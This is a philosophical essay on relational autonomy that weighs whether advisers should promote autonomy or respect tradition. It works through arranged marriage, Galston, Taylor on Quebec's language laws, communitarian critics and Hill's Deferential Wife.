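# Relational autonomy and the choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition

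## The choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition

Personal autonomy means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. The idea is central to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's liberalism. In everyday life, it mostly protects people from paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for her own good. Other people need a very good reason to do this to an autonomous adult. Accounts of "relational autonomy", most of them by feminist philosophers writing since the 1980s, hold that social relationships help to produce autonomy or are part of what it is.

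These accounts bear on a difficult choice that doctors, teachers, clergy and friends face when they advise someone who lives by a tradition. These advisers can promote autonomy, which means strengthening the person's ability and opportunity to judge and choose, including about the tradition itself. Or they can respect tradition, which means helping her live by her community's way of life without pressing her to examine it. The two stances are often indistinguishable.

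They do come apart over a request like this one. A woman tells an adviser that her parents have arranged a marriage for her, and asks for help in accepting it. She is an adult, and nobody has threatened her. (Both stances would treat a forced marriage as an emergency, so it makes a poor test.)

An adviser set on promoting the woman's autonomy would treat the acceptance as still open. The adviser would ask what she thinks of the man, whether she could say no, what she would lose by refusing, and which reasons for the match would still move her if her parents had no opinion. The adviser might also suggest waiting a month or talking to a cousin who turned a match down. The adviser would not be trying to stop the wedding, and would be content if she thought it all through and went ahead.

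An adviser who respects the tradition would aim to help her accept the marriage. They would discuss what the marriage means to the family, how her married sisters got through the first year, which worries she could take to her mother or a religious teacher, and how custom lets her get to know the man beforehand. The adviser would listen to any doubts she raised but would not probe for them.

The first adviser thinks the second has sided with the parents in the name of tact, while the second thinks the first has answered a question the woman never asked and brought in a foreign idea of what makes a marriage sound. Her own words don't settle the matter, because "help in accepting" could come from someone who has decided and wants some peace, or from someone who has given up. Philosophers disagree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists arranged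 marriage among the practices that divide feminists. Some think such constraints undermine a woman's autonomy, and others think she can accept them autonomously.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, a goal that few people or none ever reach. The woman has basic autonomy on almost any view, so neither adviser may simply overrule her. The advisers disagree about whether to nudge her towards ideal autonomy when she came for something else.

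### Galston's two liberalisms

The same disagreement arises over what the state should do. *After Autonomy* (Washington Examiner, 2002), Peter Berkowitz's review of William Galston's work, explains that Galston, a political theorist who advised President Clinton on domestic policy, traces the disagreement to two sources of liberal thought. One is what Galston calls the post-Reformation project, in which liberals, after Europe's wars of religion, wanted only to stop people of different faiths from killing each other. The other is the Enlightenment's hope of autonomy, which Galston defines as "liberation through reason from externally imposed authority". Under a liberalism of autonomy, the state should therefore raise citizens who examine the life they inherited, mainly through its schools, while under a liberalism of diversity it should leave room for lives of devotion and deference.

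Galston sides with diversity on the basis of value pluralism, the view that genuine goods differ in kind and that no single ranking of them is correct. In *Freedom of Conscience* (2004), Galston infers that no one way of life is best for everybody, and argues for a presumption in favour of "expressive liberty", the freedom of individuals and groups to live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning.

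Two American court cases show the stakes of this choice. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school two years before the legal age of sixteen. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* a federal appeals court refused to excuse the children of fundamentalist Christians from textbooks that contradicted their parents' beliefs. Liberals who favor promoting autonomy tend to think the courts got *Yoder* wrong and *Mozert* right, while Galston thinks the reverse.

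Autonomy liberals are happy for a person to choose a life of strict religious obedience, as Weinstock points out in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*. They insist only that she choose it, or at least assent without coercion to the tradition she inherited, because they hold that a way of life has value only if the person living it has in some sense chosen it. Galston's side denies this, holding that a life of inherited duty can be good even if the person living it never stood back and endorsed it. This also seems to be the main disagreement between the two advisers. One believes that the marriage will be worth more to the woman if she has examined it, and the other sees no reason to think so. Weinstock himself leans towards autonomy, arguing that nobody can value anything without some degree of autonomous choice.

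In *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of Galston's book of the same name, Green objects that Galston starts from people leading their own lives but ends up protecting some people who lead other people's lives for them. Green distinguishes deciding to drop out of school from deciding to remove somebody else from school. An arranged marriage between adults falls somewhere between these cases, since the parents choose and the daughter agrees.

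Galston's argument about the state applies less to an adviser than one might expect. In a talk on the book, published by the Pew Research Center as *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he said that the principles of a liberal regime need not go "all the way down" through every church, club and family. But he was ruling out coercion, and an adviser coerces nobody. In *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston* (2006), a later exchange with Merrill and six other questioners, he added that citizens outside a religious community are free to challenge its principles. So an adviser could accept everything Galston says about government and still ask the woman whether she wants this marriage. The doubt underlying his politics, that an examined life is always the better one, does apply to an adviser.

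### The complaint about atomism

Galston objects to the weight liberals give to autonomy, while a number of feminist philosophers criticized the concept itself. They were responding to Kant, for whom the autonomous will makes its own moral law uninfluenced by the desires a person happens to have, and to John Rawls, whose ideal choosers settle the principles of justice without knowing their own social position, talents or idea of a good life. The critics called this picture of the person atomistic because it starts with a complete, self-sufficient individual and adds relationships afterwards.

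Feminist critics had a factual objection and a political one to the dominant theories of autonomy. *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the factual objection that nobody in these theories seems to have been born or brought up. The theories leave out mothers and other caregivers, and start with adults who already have desires and the ability to reason. The political objection is that if being a woman involves valuing relationships, and being autonomous involves repudiating them, women lose the social and political advantages of being considered autonomous. Communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor had a similar worry, that social ties define the self and so nobody can step back from all of them to pass judgment.

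Some feminists, including Alison Jaggar and Claudia Card, dismissed autonomy as an outdated masculine ideal. Mackenzie and Stoljar (2000) rejected that conclusion and set out to revise the concept in *Relational Autonomy*, the essay collection that gave the field its usual name. There is a good case for revising it, because the complaint about atomism counts against self-sufficiency, which is different from self-direction. A woman who depends on her family every day may still act on her own values.

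Feminists also needed the concept of autonomy. A girl raised to expect little may grow up to want little and get what she wants. Anyone who judges her life by whether her desires are satisfied will then find nothing wrong. To say that something has gone wrong, a critic needs to distinguish her own wants from adaptive preferences, which are preferences fitted to restricted or oppressive circumstances, often without the person noticing. This distinction is about autonomy, and the communitarian point that communities make the self doesn't supply it, because a community can do so badly.

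The repaired concept was therefore meant from the start to explain both the social side of self-direction and how oppression damages it, and Mackenzie (2021), in *Relational autonomy*, still uses it for both. Because self-direction is partly social, the adviser has reason not to urge the woman to give less weight to her role as a daughter. But because oppression can damage self-direction, the adviser also has reason to ask how she came to be willing.

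### Two ways of sorting the accounts

Relational accounts differ from one another in two respects that matter for everything that follows.

Accounts of autonomy differ on whether values are part of its definition. On a *procedural* account, any choice is autonomous if the person endorsed it, or would have endorsed it, through the right kind of reflection. On Marilyn Friedman's procedural view, a woman who reflects and finds that she really cares about a religious norm of wifely obedience is autonomous when she obeys. *Substantive* accounts require more than reflection. Weakly substantive accounts require certain attitudes towards oneself. Carolyn McLeod, for example, makes autonomy depend on a self-trust that includes a sense of one's own moral worth. Strongly substantive accounts rule out some choices by their content, so a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous however carefully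 the person arrived at it.

Philosophers like procedural accounts because they make it hard to pass off one's own values as somebody else's autonomy. But an upbringing thorough enough to shape a woman's wishes may also shape how she reflects on them, in which case her endorsement of them is weak evidence that she is autonomous. Even Friedman, who counts the obedient wife as autonomous, considers her less so than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

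Accounts of relational autonomy also differ on what relationships do. On a *causally relational* account, autonomy is a fact about the individual, and relationships help or hinder its development and use. Diana Meyers, for example, argues that the way Western societies raise girls can make them better at discovering what they feel but worse at defining and directing their lives. On a *constitutively relational* account, social or interpersonal conditions are part of the definition of autonomy. In Susan Brison's example, a person who lacks a wide enough range of significant options is less autonomous for that reason alone, no matter how sharp her mind is.

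Procedural accounts often line up with causal ones, and substantive accounts with constitutive ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives gives exceptions. Andrea Westlund defines autonomy partly by answerability, a disposition to answer for one's commitments when others question them. Her definition includes other people but puts no limits on the content of the commitments. The same entry classes strongly substantive accounts as constitutively relational, because they require a choice to match a correct standard that exists outside the chooser's mind. This stretches the word "relational" a good deal, since a moral standard is not another person.

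### Three claims about close ties

People who say that autonomy is relational may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean only that autonomy is *compatible* with close ties, so that a person can be self-directing while she depends on her family and cares what they think. This is surely true, but it barely affects the choice, because autonomy liberals of the kind Weinstock describes already accept it. It rules out the crude view that promoting autonomy means getting the client to leave home, but the adviser who asked all those questions about the marriage can accept it and keep asking them.

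They may mean that autonomy *develops through* close ties. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. If so, an adviser who cares about the woman's autonomy has a reason to protect her relationship with her parents, and both advisers may well recommend a long talk with her mother. But this agreement depends on the relationship being a good one. Friedman says that families can supply confidence and role models, but that oppressive ones can stunt the capacity to reflect. Even parents who taught their daughter to think for herself may find that she uses the skill to turn down the man they picked.

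Or they may mean that autonomy partly *consists in* relationships. Of the three claims, only this one could fundamentally undermine the choice between promoting autonomy and respecting tradition. If a woman's standing among her own people were part of her self-direction, an adviser could not build up her autonomy by loosening her ties to them.

But even if autonomy requires some relationships, it doesn't follow that it requires these ones, with these parents, on these terms. The conditions philosophers include in their definitions are things like answerability to critics or a decent range of options, which a tradition may provide or withhold. Where it withholds them, a constitutive account makes the conflict sharper, because the woman then falls short of autonomy even if she has reflected on her situation and is at peace with it.

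### When an account dissolves the choice

An account of autonomy *dissolves* the choice only if, for anyone who accepts it, both stances lead to the same conduct in every case. One clear case where they differ is enough to show that an account doesn't do this. An account *narrows* the choice if the stances lead to the same conduct in some cases but not in others. It *relocates* the choice if a new conflict of the same kind appears at another point, where the adviser must again either apply a standard that the client didn't ask for or go along with her way of life and risk leaving her worse off. An account can both narrow and relocate the choice.

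Promoting autonomy and respecting tradition have to be compared as things advisers do. Otherwise, one could define "autonomy" as faithful membership of a community and conclude that the two stances coincide, which would not help an adviser decide whether to ask the woman if she could refuse.

The conflict is likely to shift to how to distinguish supportive relationships from oppressive ones. Two advisers might agree that supportive relationships build autonomy and oppressive ones damage it, but disagree about which kind the woman has with her parents, or about whether that is for her to judge.

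Galston opposes state promotion of autonomy but still requires the state to protect each member's right to leave a community, and Green notes that this right must be effective and not merely formal. Merrill asked Galston whether people must be autonomous to use the right, in which case the state would have to educate them for autonomy after all. Galston replied that autonomy, as theorists now use the word, implies highly developed powers of criticism, of oneself and of one's community, and that leaving requires far less. In his view, the state must prevent isolation that amounts to brainwashing and property rules that in effect nullify the right to leave, such as those under which departing members forfeit fully communal property, but it should not promote the outlook of Socrates or Mill.

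That narrows the disagreement, since both kinds of liberal would now act against brainwashing, and Weinstock suspects that concessions on each side may eventually blur the distinction between the two positions. The disagreement also shifts to what a person needs in order to be able to leave. An autonomy liberal will say that a girl who has hardly met anyone from outside her community can't really leave until she has seen how other people live, even if nobody has locked her in or threatened to take her property. Galston's side can answer that showing her other ways of life is exactly what the state was supposed to stay out of, so the two sides still disagree about schools.

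## Quebec's language laws and Charles Taylor's account of the self

In Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, the law took the choice of school away from many parents. Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), describes the province's language laws as they stood at the time. French-speaking and immigrant parents could not send their children to English-language schools, though English-speaking Canadians could. Businesses with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and shops could not put up signs in any other language. (Taylor is a philosopher from Montreal. James Stacey Taylor, who also writes on autonomy, is somebody else.)

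The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the sign law but accepted that Quebec could require French as long as another language could appear beside it. The province then brought the ban back under a clause of Canada's 1982 Charter of Rights that lets legislatures override the courts for a limited time. In 1993 it allowed other languages on signs where French was markedly predominant.

The school law is the better test of Taylor's views because it restricted the people whose language it protected. A French-speaking mother in Montreal might love her language and still want her son to go to school in English, the language of most North American employers. To protect her tradition, the province denied her the choice of an English school, which her English-speaking neighbours had, and so limited her say in how her own family carried that tradition on.

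### Survival as a public goal

Critics elsewhere in Canada said the laws violated individual rights and favoured one group of citizens over the rest. Taylor connects their view with that of American liberals such as Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a state shows its citizens equal respect by taking no side on what makes a life good. Quebec's governments took a side by treating the survival of French culture as a good, even though some residents would have preferred to leave that culture behind.

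A neutral state could protect French as a resource, like clean air, for anyone who wants it. Taylor replies that Quebeckers also wanted there to be people in the future who would want to speak French. Their policies "actively seek to create members of the community". He thinks a society may pursue such a goal and remain liberal, provided it respects people who don't share it and protects everyone's fundamental rights.

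Those rights include life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion, and Taylor holds that no cultural goal can override them. He distinguishes them from privileges, which are important but which a state may restrict for a strong public reason. He counts the freedom to choose the language of a shop sign as a privilege.

This line is hard to draw for Quebec's language laws. Free speech is on Taylor's list, and the judges who struck down the sign ban treated a shop sign as a form of expression. School choice is not on the list, but many parents would include it. So Taylor has to show that cultural survival is a good enough reason to restrict freedoms that many people regard as basic. He can best support this claim with his account of the self.

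### The argument beneath the laws

*Theorizing politics*, a chapter on Taylor's political thought, separates his ontological claims, about what people are like, from his advocacy claims, about what a society should do. Taylor himself recommended the division. It makes his task here clearer, since he has to get from a view of how people become themselves to a policy on schools. An argument that might do it is spread over several works that he wrote between 1977 and 1992:

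1. People form their identities in dialogue with others.
2. Their choices matter only against standards they did not invent.
3. They can develop and keep the capacity to choose only in a culture that sustains it.
4. So anyone who values that capacity has a duty to sustain that culture.

The claim about dialogue comes from *The Politics of Recognition*. People learn the languages in which they define themselves, including those of gesture, art and love, from others who matter to them. Taylor denies that they can then use these languages alone. A grown woman still works out who she is in response to what her parents wanted to see in her, and her conversation with them continues in her head after they die. If she values things that she can enjoy only with a person she loves, that person becomes part of who she is. Taylor suggests that even a hermit is in dialogue with God.

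This claim is plausible, and it is stronger than the claim that upbringing shapes people. But it concerns identity, which is different from self-direction. Taylor adds that people define themselves "sometimes in struggle against" what others want to see in them. A daughter who rejects the husband her parents chose is therefore as much in dialogue with them as one who accepts him. An adviser can't decide whether to help her accept the marriage just from knowing that her family made her who she is.

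Taylor argues that dialogue can also harm people. They depend on others for their sense of who they are, so they need recognition, and others can injure them by reflecting back a demeaning picture. One of his first examples is the feminist argument that women in patriarchal societies learn to see themselves as inferior, and so may be unable to use new opportunities when the old obstacles are gone. On this account, English Canadians harm French Canadians by looking down on them. But a French-speaking community also harms its girls if it teaches them that they count for less, and respect from English Canada will not help those girls.

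The claim about standards rests on "strong evaluation", which Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats as Taylor's central concept. In his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, Taylor argues that people attribute to human agents, but not to animals, the ability to judge their own desires as better or worse, and not merely as stronger or weaker. Someone choosing between two cakes only has to notice which she wants more, but someone who wants to run away from a fight can also judge that desire cowardly, however strong it is. Taylor calls a person who only ever compares the strength of her desires a "simple weigher". According to *Strong Evaluations*, a chapter on his work, such a person's preferences lack reflexivity, articulacy and depth.

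People don't invent standards like cowardice for themselves. Taylor develops this point in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991). Its first chapter, *Three Malaises*, discusses the fear that self-absorption has flattened and narrowed modern lives. Taylor has some sympathy with the ideal of being true to oneself, but argues that choosing something isn't enough to make it worthwhile. A person can't make wiggling her toes in warm mud the most significant thing in her life by deciding that it is. Her choices can matter only if some things are important regardless of what she chooses.

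An adviser who wants to promote autonomy can accept all of this. The chooser's standards have to come from outside her, but they needn't come from her parents, or all from one source. A woman may measure a proposed marriage against her religion's teaching on consent, a novel she loved, and the example of an aunt who married for love. A woman skilled in strong evaluation can also question her own motives. She can ask whether her willingness to marry is loyalty or fear, which is very close to what an adviser promoting her autonomy would want her to ask.

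In his 1979 essay *Atomism*, Taylor argues that people have a duty to belong to a society and support it. He uses the title word loosely for social contract theories and their successors. He criticizes Robert Nozick, among others, for giving individuals strong rights but no equally basic duty of this kind. In Taylor's view, people have rights because they have capacities that command respect, among them the capacity to choose how to live.

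Taylor argues that anyone who believes people have a right to choose must also think it good for them to develop the capacity to choose. It would be odd to defend the right and not care whether people grew up able to use it. But people develop this capacity only with a great deal of help from families, schools, courts, newspapers and public debate. So anyone who believes in individual rights has an obligation to support the kind of society that produces people who can use them.

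Nozick's defenders can raise two objections to this argument. Respecting a capacity need not create a duty to produce more of it. And an adult who can already choose may owe her society some gratitude, but debts of gratitude have limits, and it is unclear why this one should last as long as the culture does. Taylor has a decent answer to the second objection. If the dialogue never stops, an adult's ability to judge for herself still depends on the people and institutions around her.

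More seriously, the argument supports only preserving some culture that sustains choice, while Taylor needs it to support preserving French Quebec in particular. Ontario also has schools, courts and newspapers that sustain choice. The Montreal boy whose mother wants him to go to an English school would leave it able to choose. If everyone in Quebec gradually switched to English, many people would lose something they loved, but their grandchildren would probably be no less able to direct their own lives.

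The argument is that people should sustain a culture because it produces people who can choose. It therefore counts against a tradition that discourages choice, and a community that trains its daughters not to choose cannot use it to claim support. An adviser who followed the argument would still be promoting autonomy.

Taylor does offer a separate reason to take particular traditions seriously. He presumes that any culture that has animated a whole society over a long period contains something important for all human beings. This is a starting hypothesis that only study of the culture can confirm. Study may also change the student's own standards, since someone who listens to an Indian raga with expectations formed by European keyboard music will miss the point. But Taylor rejects the demand that study must end in a favourable verdict, and he does not extend the presumption to short phases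 of a culture or to the culture of only part of a society. The presumption gives an adviser a reason to learn what an arranged marriage means to the people who arrange it, but not to assume that the custom is a valuable part of their culture.

### Whose culture, and for how long

The liberal Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka better explains the link between people and their own culture. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he argues that a culture gives people their context of choice, meaning the ways of life open to them and the language in which those ways make sense. People can't easily replace the culture they grew up in, so members of a minority whose culture is under pressure may be entitled to extra rights or resources.

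Kymlicka separates the existence of a culture from its character at a given time. In the 1960s Quebeckers took control of their schools and hospitals from the Catholic Church and gave up much of their old way of life, but they remained a French-speaking society with a wide range of options. A state that protects the context of choice would protect that society, but would have no grounds for protecting the Church's place in it. An adviser could follow the same rule and help a woman remain part of her community without treating its every custom as a condition of belonging.

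Taylor replies that Kymlicka's reasoning may be valid for people alive now who can flourish only in their own culture, but that it does not justify measures to ensure the culture's survival through indefinite future generations, which is what French Canadians mean by *la survivance*. Taylor is surely right about what they want, but that doesn't show that they are entitled to it. On Kymlicka's view, each generation has a claim to the culture it grows up in, so the claim continues as long as parents raise French-speaking children. The two philosophers disagree about whether a state may act to ensure that there are such children, as Quebec did by sending immigrants' children to French schools.

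Jürgen Habermas thinks that nobody can guarantee a culture's survival without spoiling the culture. In his reply to Taylor in *Multiculturalism*, a collection built around Taylor's essay, he warns against treating cultures like endangered species. Biologists can conserve a species without its consent, but a culture normally lasts because the people it has shaped are convinced by it and carry it on. Guaranteeing its survival would rob them of the "freedom to say yes or no". Habermas applies this even to the Amish, whose exemption from schooling Galston defends. He accepts much of Taylor's account of the self, and argues that because people's identities depend on shared ways of life, a state can't protect individuals without protecting those ways of life too. He thinks ordinary individual rights, fully worked out, will provide this protection, and that these rights don't depend on whether the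 culture is any good.

Languages are an awkward case for Habermas. A French-speaking parent may be convinced that French should survive and still see that her own child would gain from an English school. If every parent reasons like this, French declines even though they all wanted to keep it. A law that binds everyone could achieve what they want but can't bring about individually. Habermas can accept such a law because he lets citizens write a shared idea of the good into their legal order, so long as they don't privilege one way of life at the expense of others. Courtois (2000), in *Habermas et la question du nationalisme*, agrees with him that collective identities and individual rights can be reconciled without special group rights, but thinks he underrates the nation-state as a legitimate ideal for national minorities.

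The defence of the law as a way of keeping a shared promise covers parents who want French to survive, but not the immigrant or the French speaker who doesn't much care. It is also hard to apply to arranged marriage. Other families can go on arranging matches after one daughter refuses, so her parents can't say that the custom depends on her consent.

In his reply to Taylor in the same book, Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that Quebeckers would not be satisfied if the government paid unrelated people on a Pacific island to keep up French Canadian culture. They want their own descendants to do it, so the demand falls on particular children. Appiah compares this with parents of Indian origin in Britain who want their daughters to accept arranged marriages that the daughters resist. Liberals side with the daughters because they care about the daughters' autonomy, and he sees no reason to think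 differently when a whole generation tries to impose a way of life on the next. He thinks requiring French-speaking parents to have their children taught in French goes too far.

Yet Appiah also grants that children do not start out with values of their own and that adults must give them some. A French school can't be wrong just because it shapes its pupils, since every school does. It should be judged by how free it leaves them to revise those values. Quebec has a fair defence on this point, because a girl who goes through a French school can still become an atheist or a banker, learn English, or move to Vancouver. A girl whose education has prepared her only to be a particular kind of wife has less freedom to change course.

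Appiah's worry about "scripts" applies more directly to advisers. When a group wins respect for a despised identity, it tends to develop ideas of how a proper member behaves, and these can restrict people as the old insults did. Appiah, who writes as a gay black man, would much rather live with the scripts of gay liberation and Black Power than with what came before, but he would like other options. An adviser can make the same mistake out of courtesy. If he tells a client how women in her tradition generally come to terms with a match, he may be prescribing a role when she came to talk about one man and her own doubts. Taylor's point that people need others in order to define themselves does not remove this risk, because those others also provide scripts.

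### Communities found at birth

Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel are usually grouped with Taylor as communitarians, although Bell (2005) notes that critics gave them that label and that none of them offered a grand alternative to liberalism. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues that people make sense of their lives as stories, which they enter with roles already assigned, such as daughter, cousin or citizen of a particular city, and that they inherit debts and obligations with those roles. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Sandel attacks Rawls's picture of a self that stands apart from its aims and chooses among them. He argues that some attachments are constitutive, meaning that a person discovers them as part of who she is and could not drop them and remain quite the same person.

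MacIntyre and Sandel tie people to particular communities more closely than "Atomism" does. If being this family's daughter is part of who a woman is, no other family can replace it. Marilyn Friedman objects that an attachment can be part of who someone is without being good for her.

Friedman (1989), in *Feminism and Modern Friendship*, agrees that social relationships make the self, but objects to the communitarians' focus on families, neighbourhoods and nations. People are born into these communities, many of which have exploited women and excluded outsiders. MacIntyre writes as if these communities' expectations of their members were legitimate, which a woman may need to dispute. According to the Feminist Theory Website, Friedman keeps some of liberalism's individualism partly so that people can resist oppressive communities. *Responding to Liberalism's "Woman Problem"* (1994), a Yale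 dissertation, likewise calls individualism an important weapon for women's liberation.

Friedman's alternative is the community of choice, modelled on friendship. Through friends, political groups and the variety of city life, a woman can find people to talk to who see her differently from the way her family does, and can remake herself with their help. This account of the self is as social as Taylor's, and it gives an adviser something definite to suggest, such as a wider circle of acquaintances. In *Having a People*, Tessman (1996) keeps the communitarian view of the self but rejects the assumption that the communities that form people are unified. If that is right, a woman may find the people she needs within her own tradition, among members who already disagree with her parents.

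A communitarian can answer that people choose their friends by standards they learned at home, so chosen communities depend on unchosen ones. Chosen communities also do little for infants, or for old people too frail to find new friends. Friedman can accept both points, because neither shows that a daughter owes obedience to the people who raised her.

MacIntyre's better reply is that he never asked for obedience. He thinks that a living tradition is partly an argument about its own purpose, and that people who find their moral identity in a community need not accept its moral limits. This answers the charge that he tells women to put up with whatever they were born into. But it also means that tradition alone gives an adviser little guidance. If the woman can belong to her parents' tradition while disagreeing with parts of it, helping her live by it could mean helping her accept the marriage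 or helping her make a case against it, and the adviser can only find out which by asking her.

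## A wife who always defers to her husband

An adviser learns little by asking a woman what she wants if she wants whatever her husband wants. The usual test case is the Deferential Wife, a character from Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973). She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to a new city so that he can take a better job, and treats her own friendships as unimportant by comparison.

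As described, the wife is happy, and she is glad and proud to serve her husband. She isn't trading favours, such as giving way about the guests so that he will give way about the holidays. She loves him, but love doesn't fully explain why she defers, and she doesn't do it in order to be happy. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

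In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett adds the assumption that nobody is forcing the Deferential Wife to defer. If she gave in because her husband might hit her, or because a divorce would ruin her, the problem would be her circumstances and not her values, as it is for someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Garnett admits that the assumption is unrealistic, since most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships probably do so because their other options are worse. A counsellor who met someone like the Deferential Wife should therefore find out about her finances and safety before considering the philosophical questions.

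Hill suspected that servility could be as much a vice as arrogance. But if a submissive housewife sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. Drawing on Kant's remarks about respect for persons and on the unfashionable idea that people have duties to themselves, Hill argued that her fault is failing to respect herself as a moral equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a strongly substantive account of autonomy because it treats choosing subservience as a special kind of moral mistake.

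Hill describes the wife's failing well, but it is less clear that she lacks autonomy. A man who thinks his wife's interests count for less than his own is also wrong about moral equality, yet nobody concludes that he isn't running his own life. Garnett raises a similar objection to every account that disqualifies choices because of their content, including Stoljar's argument about oppressive norms. False values may be bad for the person who holds them, but a theory of autonomy has to explain why holding them is a failure of self-government.

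### Endorsing her own deference

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt judged autonomy by how a person's attitudes fit together at a given moment. People have wants, and they also have attitudes towards those wants, as when a smoker wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. On Frankfurt's account, a want is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it at this higher level. The Deferential Wife seems to identify with her wish to defer in this way. Andrea Westlund, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds her striking partly because she is so unambivalent about her role. On Frankfurt's account, the wife is therefore autonomous.

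Critics of Frankfurt imagine a hypnotist who implants both a desire and wholehearted approval of it. The victim would meet Frankfurt's condition, but she doesn't seem to be directing herself. An upbringing could have much the same effect over twenty years, so it seems to matter how the wife came to want to defer.

John Christman's account considers this history. He requires a person to be competent at reflection and to pass a test of whether a desire is really hers. In his 1991 version, she passes if she did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. In his 2009 version, she passes if critical reflection on that history would not alienate her from the desire, that is, if she would neither judge it badly nor feel bad about it. A victim of hypnosis who learned of the hypnosis would presumably be appalled, so she would fail.

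Hill doesn't mention how the Deferential Wife feels about the way she came to defer, and on Christman's account her autonomy depends on this. She might trace her deference to watching her mother serve her father first at every meal. Her deference isn't autonomous if the memory makes her angry or ashamed, but it is if she thinks fondly that this is where she learned to be a good wife.

Paul Benson objected to Christman's earlier test with the example of a successful, popular eighteen-year-old student who regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has absorbed norms of beauty so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. The same could easily be true of the wife. Christman's later test does better with a woman who feels a resentment she can't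 justify, but a thorough upbringing will have shaped her feelings too.

Better reasoning may not change the wife's choice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Susan Babbitt, who imagines giving the wife full information, good reasoning skills and a vivid sense of each choice's consequences. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose to defer, because habitual servility is part of who she thinks she is, and that she would need something like a conversion before she could choose otherwise.

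On Marilyn Friedman's procedural account, a reflective and obedient wife can be autonomous. Her reflection can lead to wholehearted commitment, half-hearted commitment or rejection. It need not be conscious or deliberate, and Friedman counts emotions as a kind of attention to what a person values. The Deferential Wife could therefore meet Friedman's threshold for autonomy without ever having deliberately thought about her marriage, provided that her deference reflects her deepest commitments.

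Friedman allows that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious conviction may meet the threshold for autonomy, since a person can care about other things more than her own future autonomy. She warns that coercion makes someone's reflections a less reliable guide to what she really cares about. An oppressive upbringing can have a similar effect, and Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, note that it can also weaken a person's concern for herself.

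Friedman still considers the obedient wife less autonomous than women who reject obedience. This explains the feeling that something is missing from the wife's life, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory that is supposed to ignore the content of choices. If two women reflect equally well and only one rejects wifely obedience, it is hard to see why she should count as more autonomous, unless it is because of what she concluded. Friedman could reply that this woman will go on using her judgement while the other will stop. But that is a prediction about their later choices, and it doesn't show that either woman chose less autonomously this time.

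Garnett doubts that any test of this kind can show that the wife lacks autonomy. Modern theories identify a person's true self by the structure or history of her attitudes, and people vary so much that any values might have the right structure and history. Garnett looks instead at her relation to her husband. A robbery victim has a strong reason to do what the robber wants simply because he wants it, whether he asks for her money or tells her to stand on one leg. The wife treats her husband's wants as the same kind of reason, although he hasn't threatened her. Garnett concludes that she lets her husband rule her, which is incompatible with ruling herself.

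He distinguishes this from love with the example of an elderly father who wants to move in with his daughter, although he would be better off in a good care home. She is obeying him if she takes him in simply because he wants it, but caring for him if she refuses for his sake. A devoted wife might likewise refuse to help her husband smoke, while the Deferential Wife would presumably buy him cigarettes.

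On Garnett's view, the wife may be fully autonomous in choosing a life of deference, but the life she chooses has less autonomy in it. This is probably the most plausible view of her, and it explains why people who read the same description disagree. Garnett thinks such a life is open to perfectionist criticism, which is criticism based on a view of what makes a life good. A counsellor would still face the difficult decision of whether to offer any to a woman who hadn't asked for it.

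### Answering for herself

Benson's own account, in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011), starts from how the wife regards herself. He argues that people can have diminished autonomy because they don't see themselves as competent or worthy to answer for their conduct. His best example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is an excitable, passionate woman whose husband is a doctor. He treats her public outbursts as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him, and the medical establishment backs him, so she has reasonable grounds to believe she is going mad. Her ability to reason is intact, but she loses her sense of her own worth and with it her autonomy.

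The Deferential Wife may also fail to see herself as fit to be the author of her own conduct, but her pride makes this hard to judge. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, points out that such a woman lacks self-worth in one sense, because she puts her own interests second at best, but has it in another, because she believes she has a proper role and plays it well. Benson asks whether she thinks she can answer to the standards that, in her view, others may fairly apply to her. If those are the standards of a good wife, she may be quite sure that she can, and Benson doesn't require her to believe that women and men are equals. The student could explain her beauty treatments with the same confidence. Benson's condition fits the doctor's wife better than it fits Hill's Deferential Wife.

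Westlund considers how the wife responds when someone questions her. Suppose a friend asks why she is leaving everyone she knows for the sake of her husband's job, and she says that he thinks it best. When the friend asks why she goes along with him, she can give no reason that doesn't also come from him. Westlund calls deference "deep" when a woman takes every such challenge to be meant for the person she defers to. She may be clever and able to construct an argument, but she doesn't expect herself to give an answer of her own. On Westlund's account, autonomy requires a disposition to answer for oneself, which the Deferential Wife almost certainly lacks, however wholeheartedly she approves of her deference.

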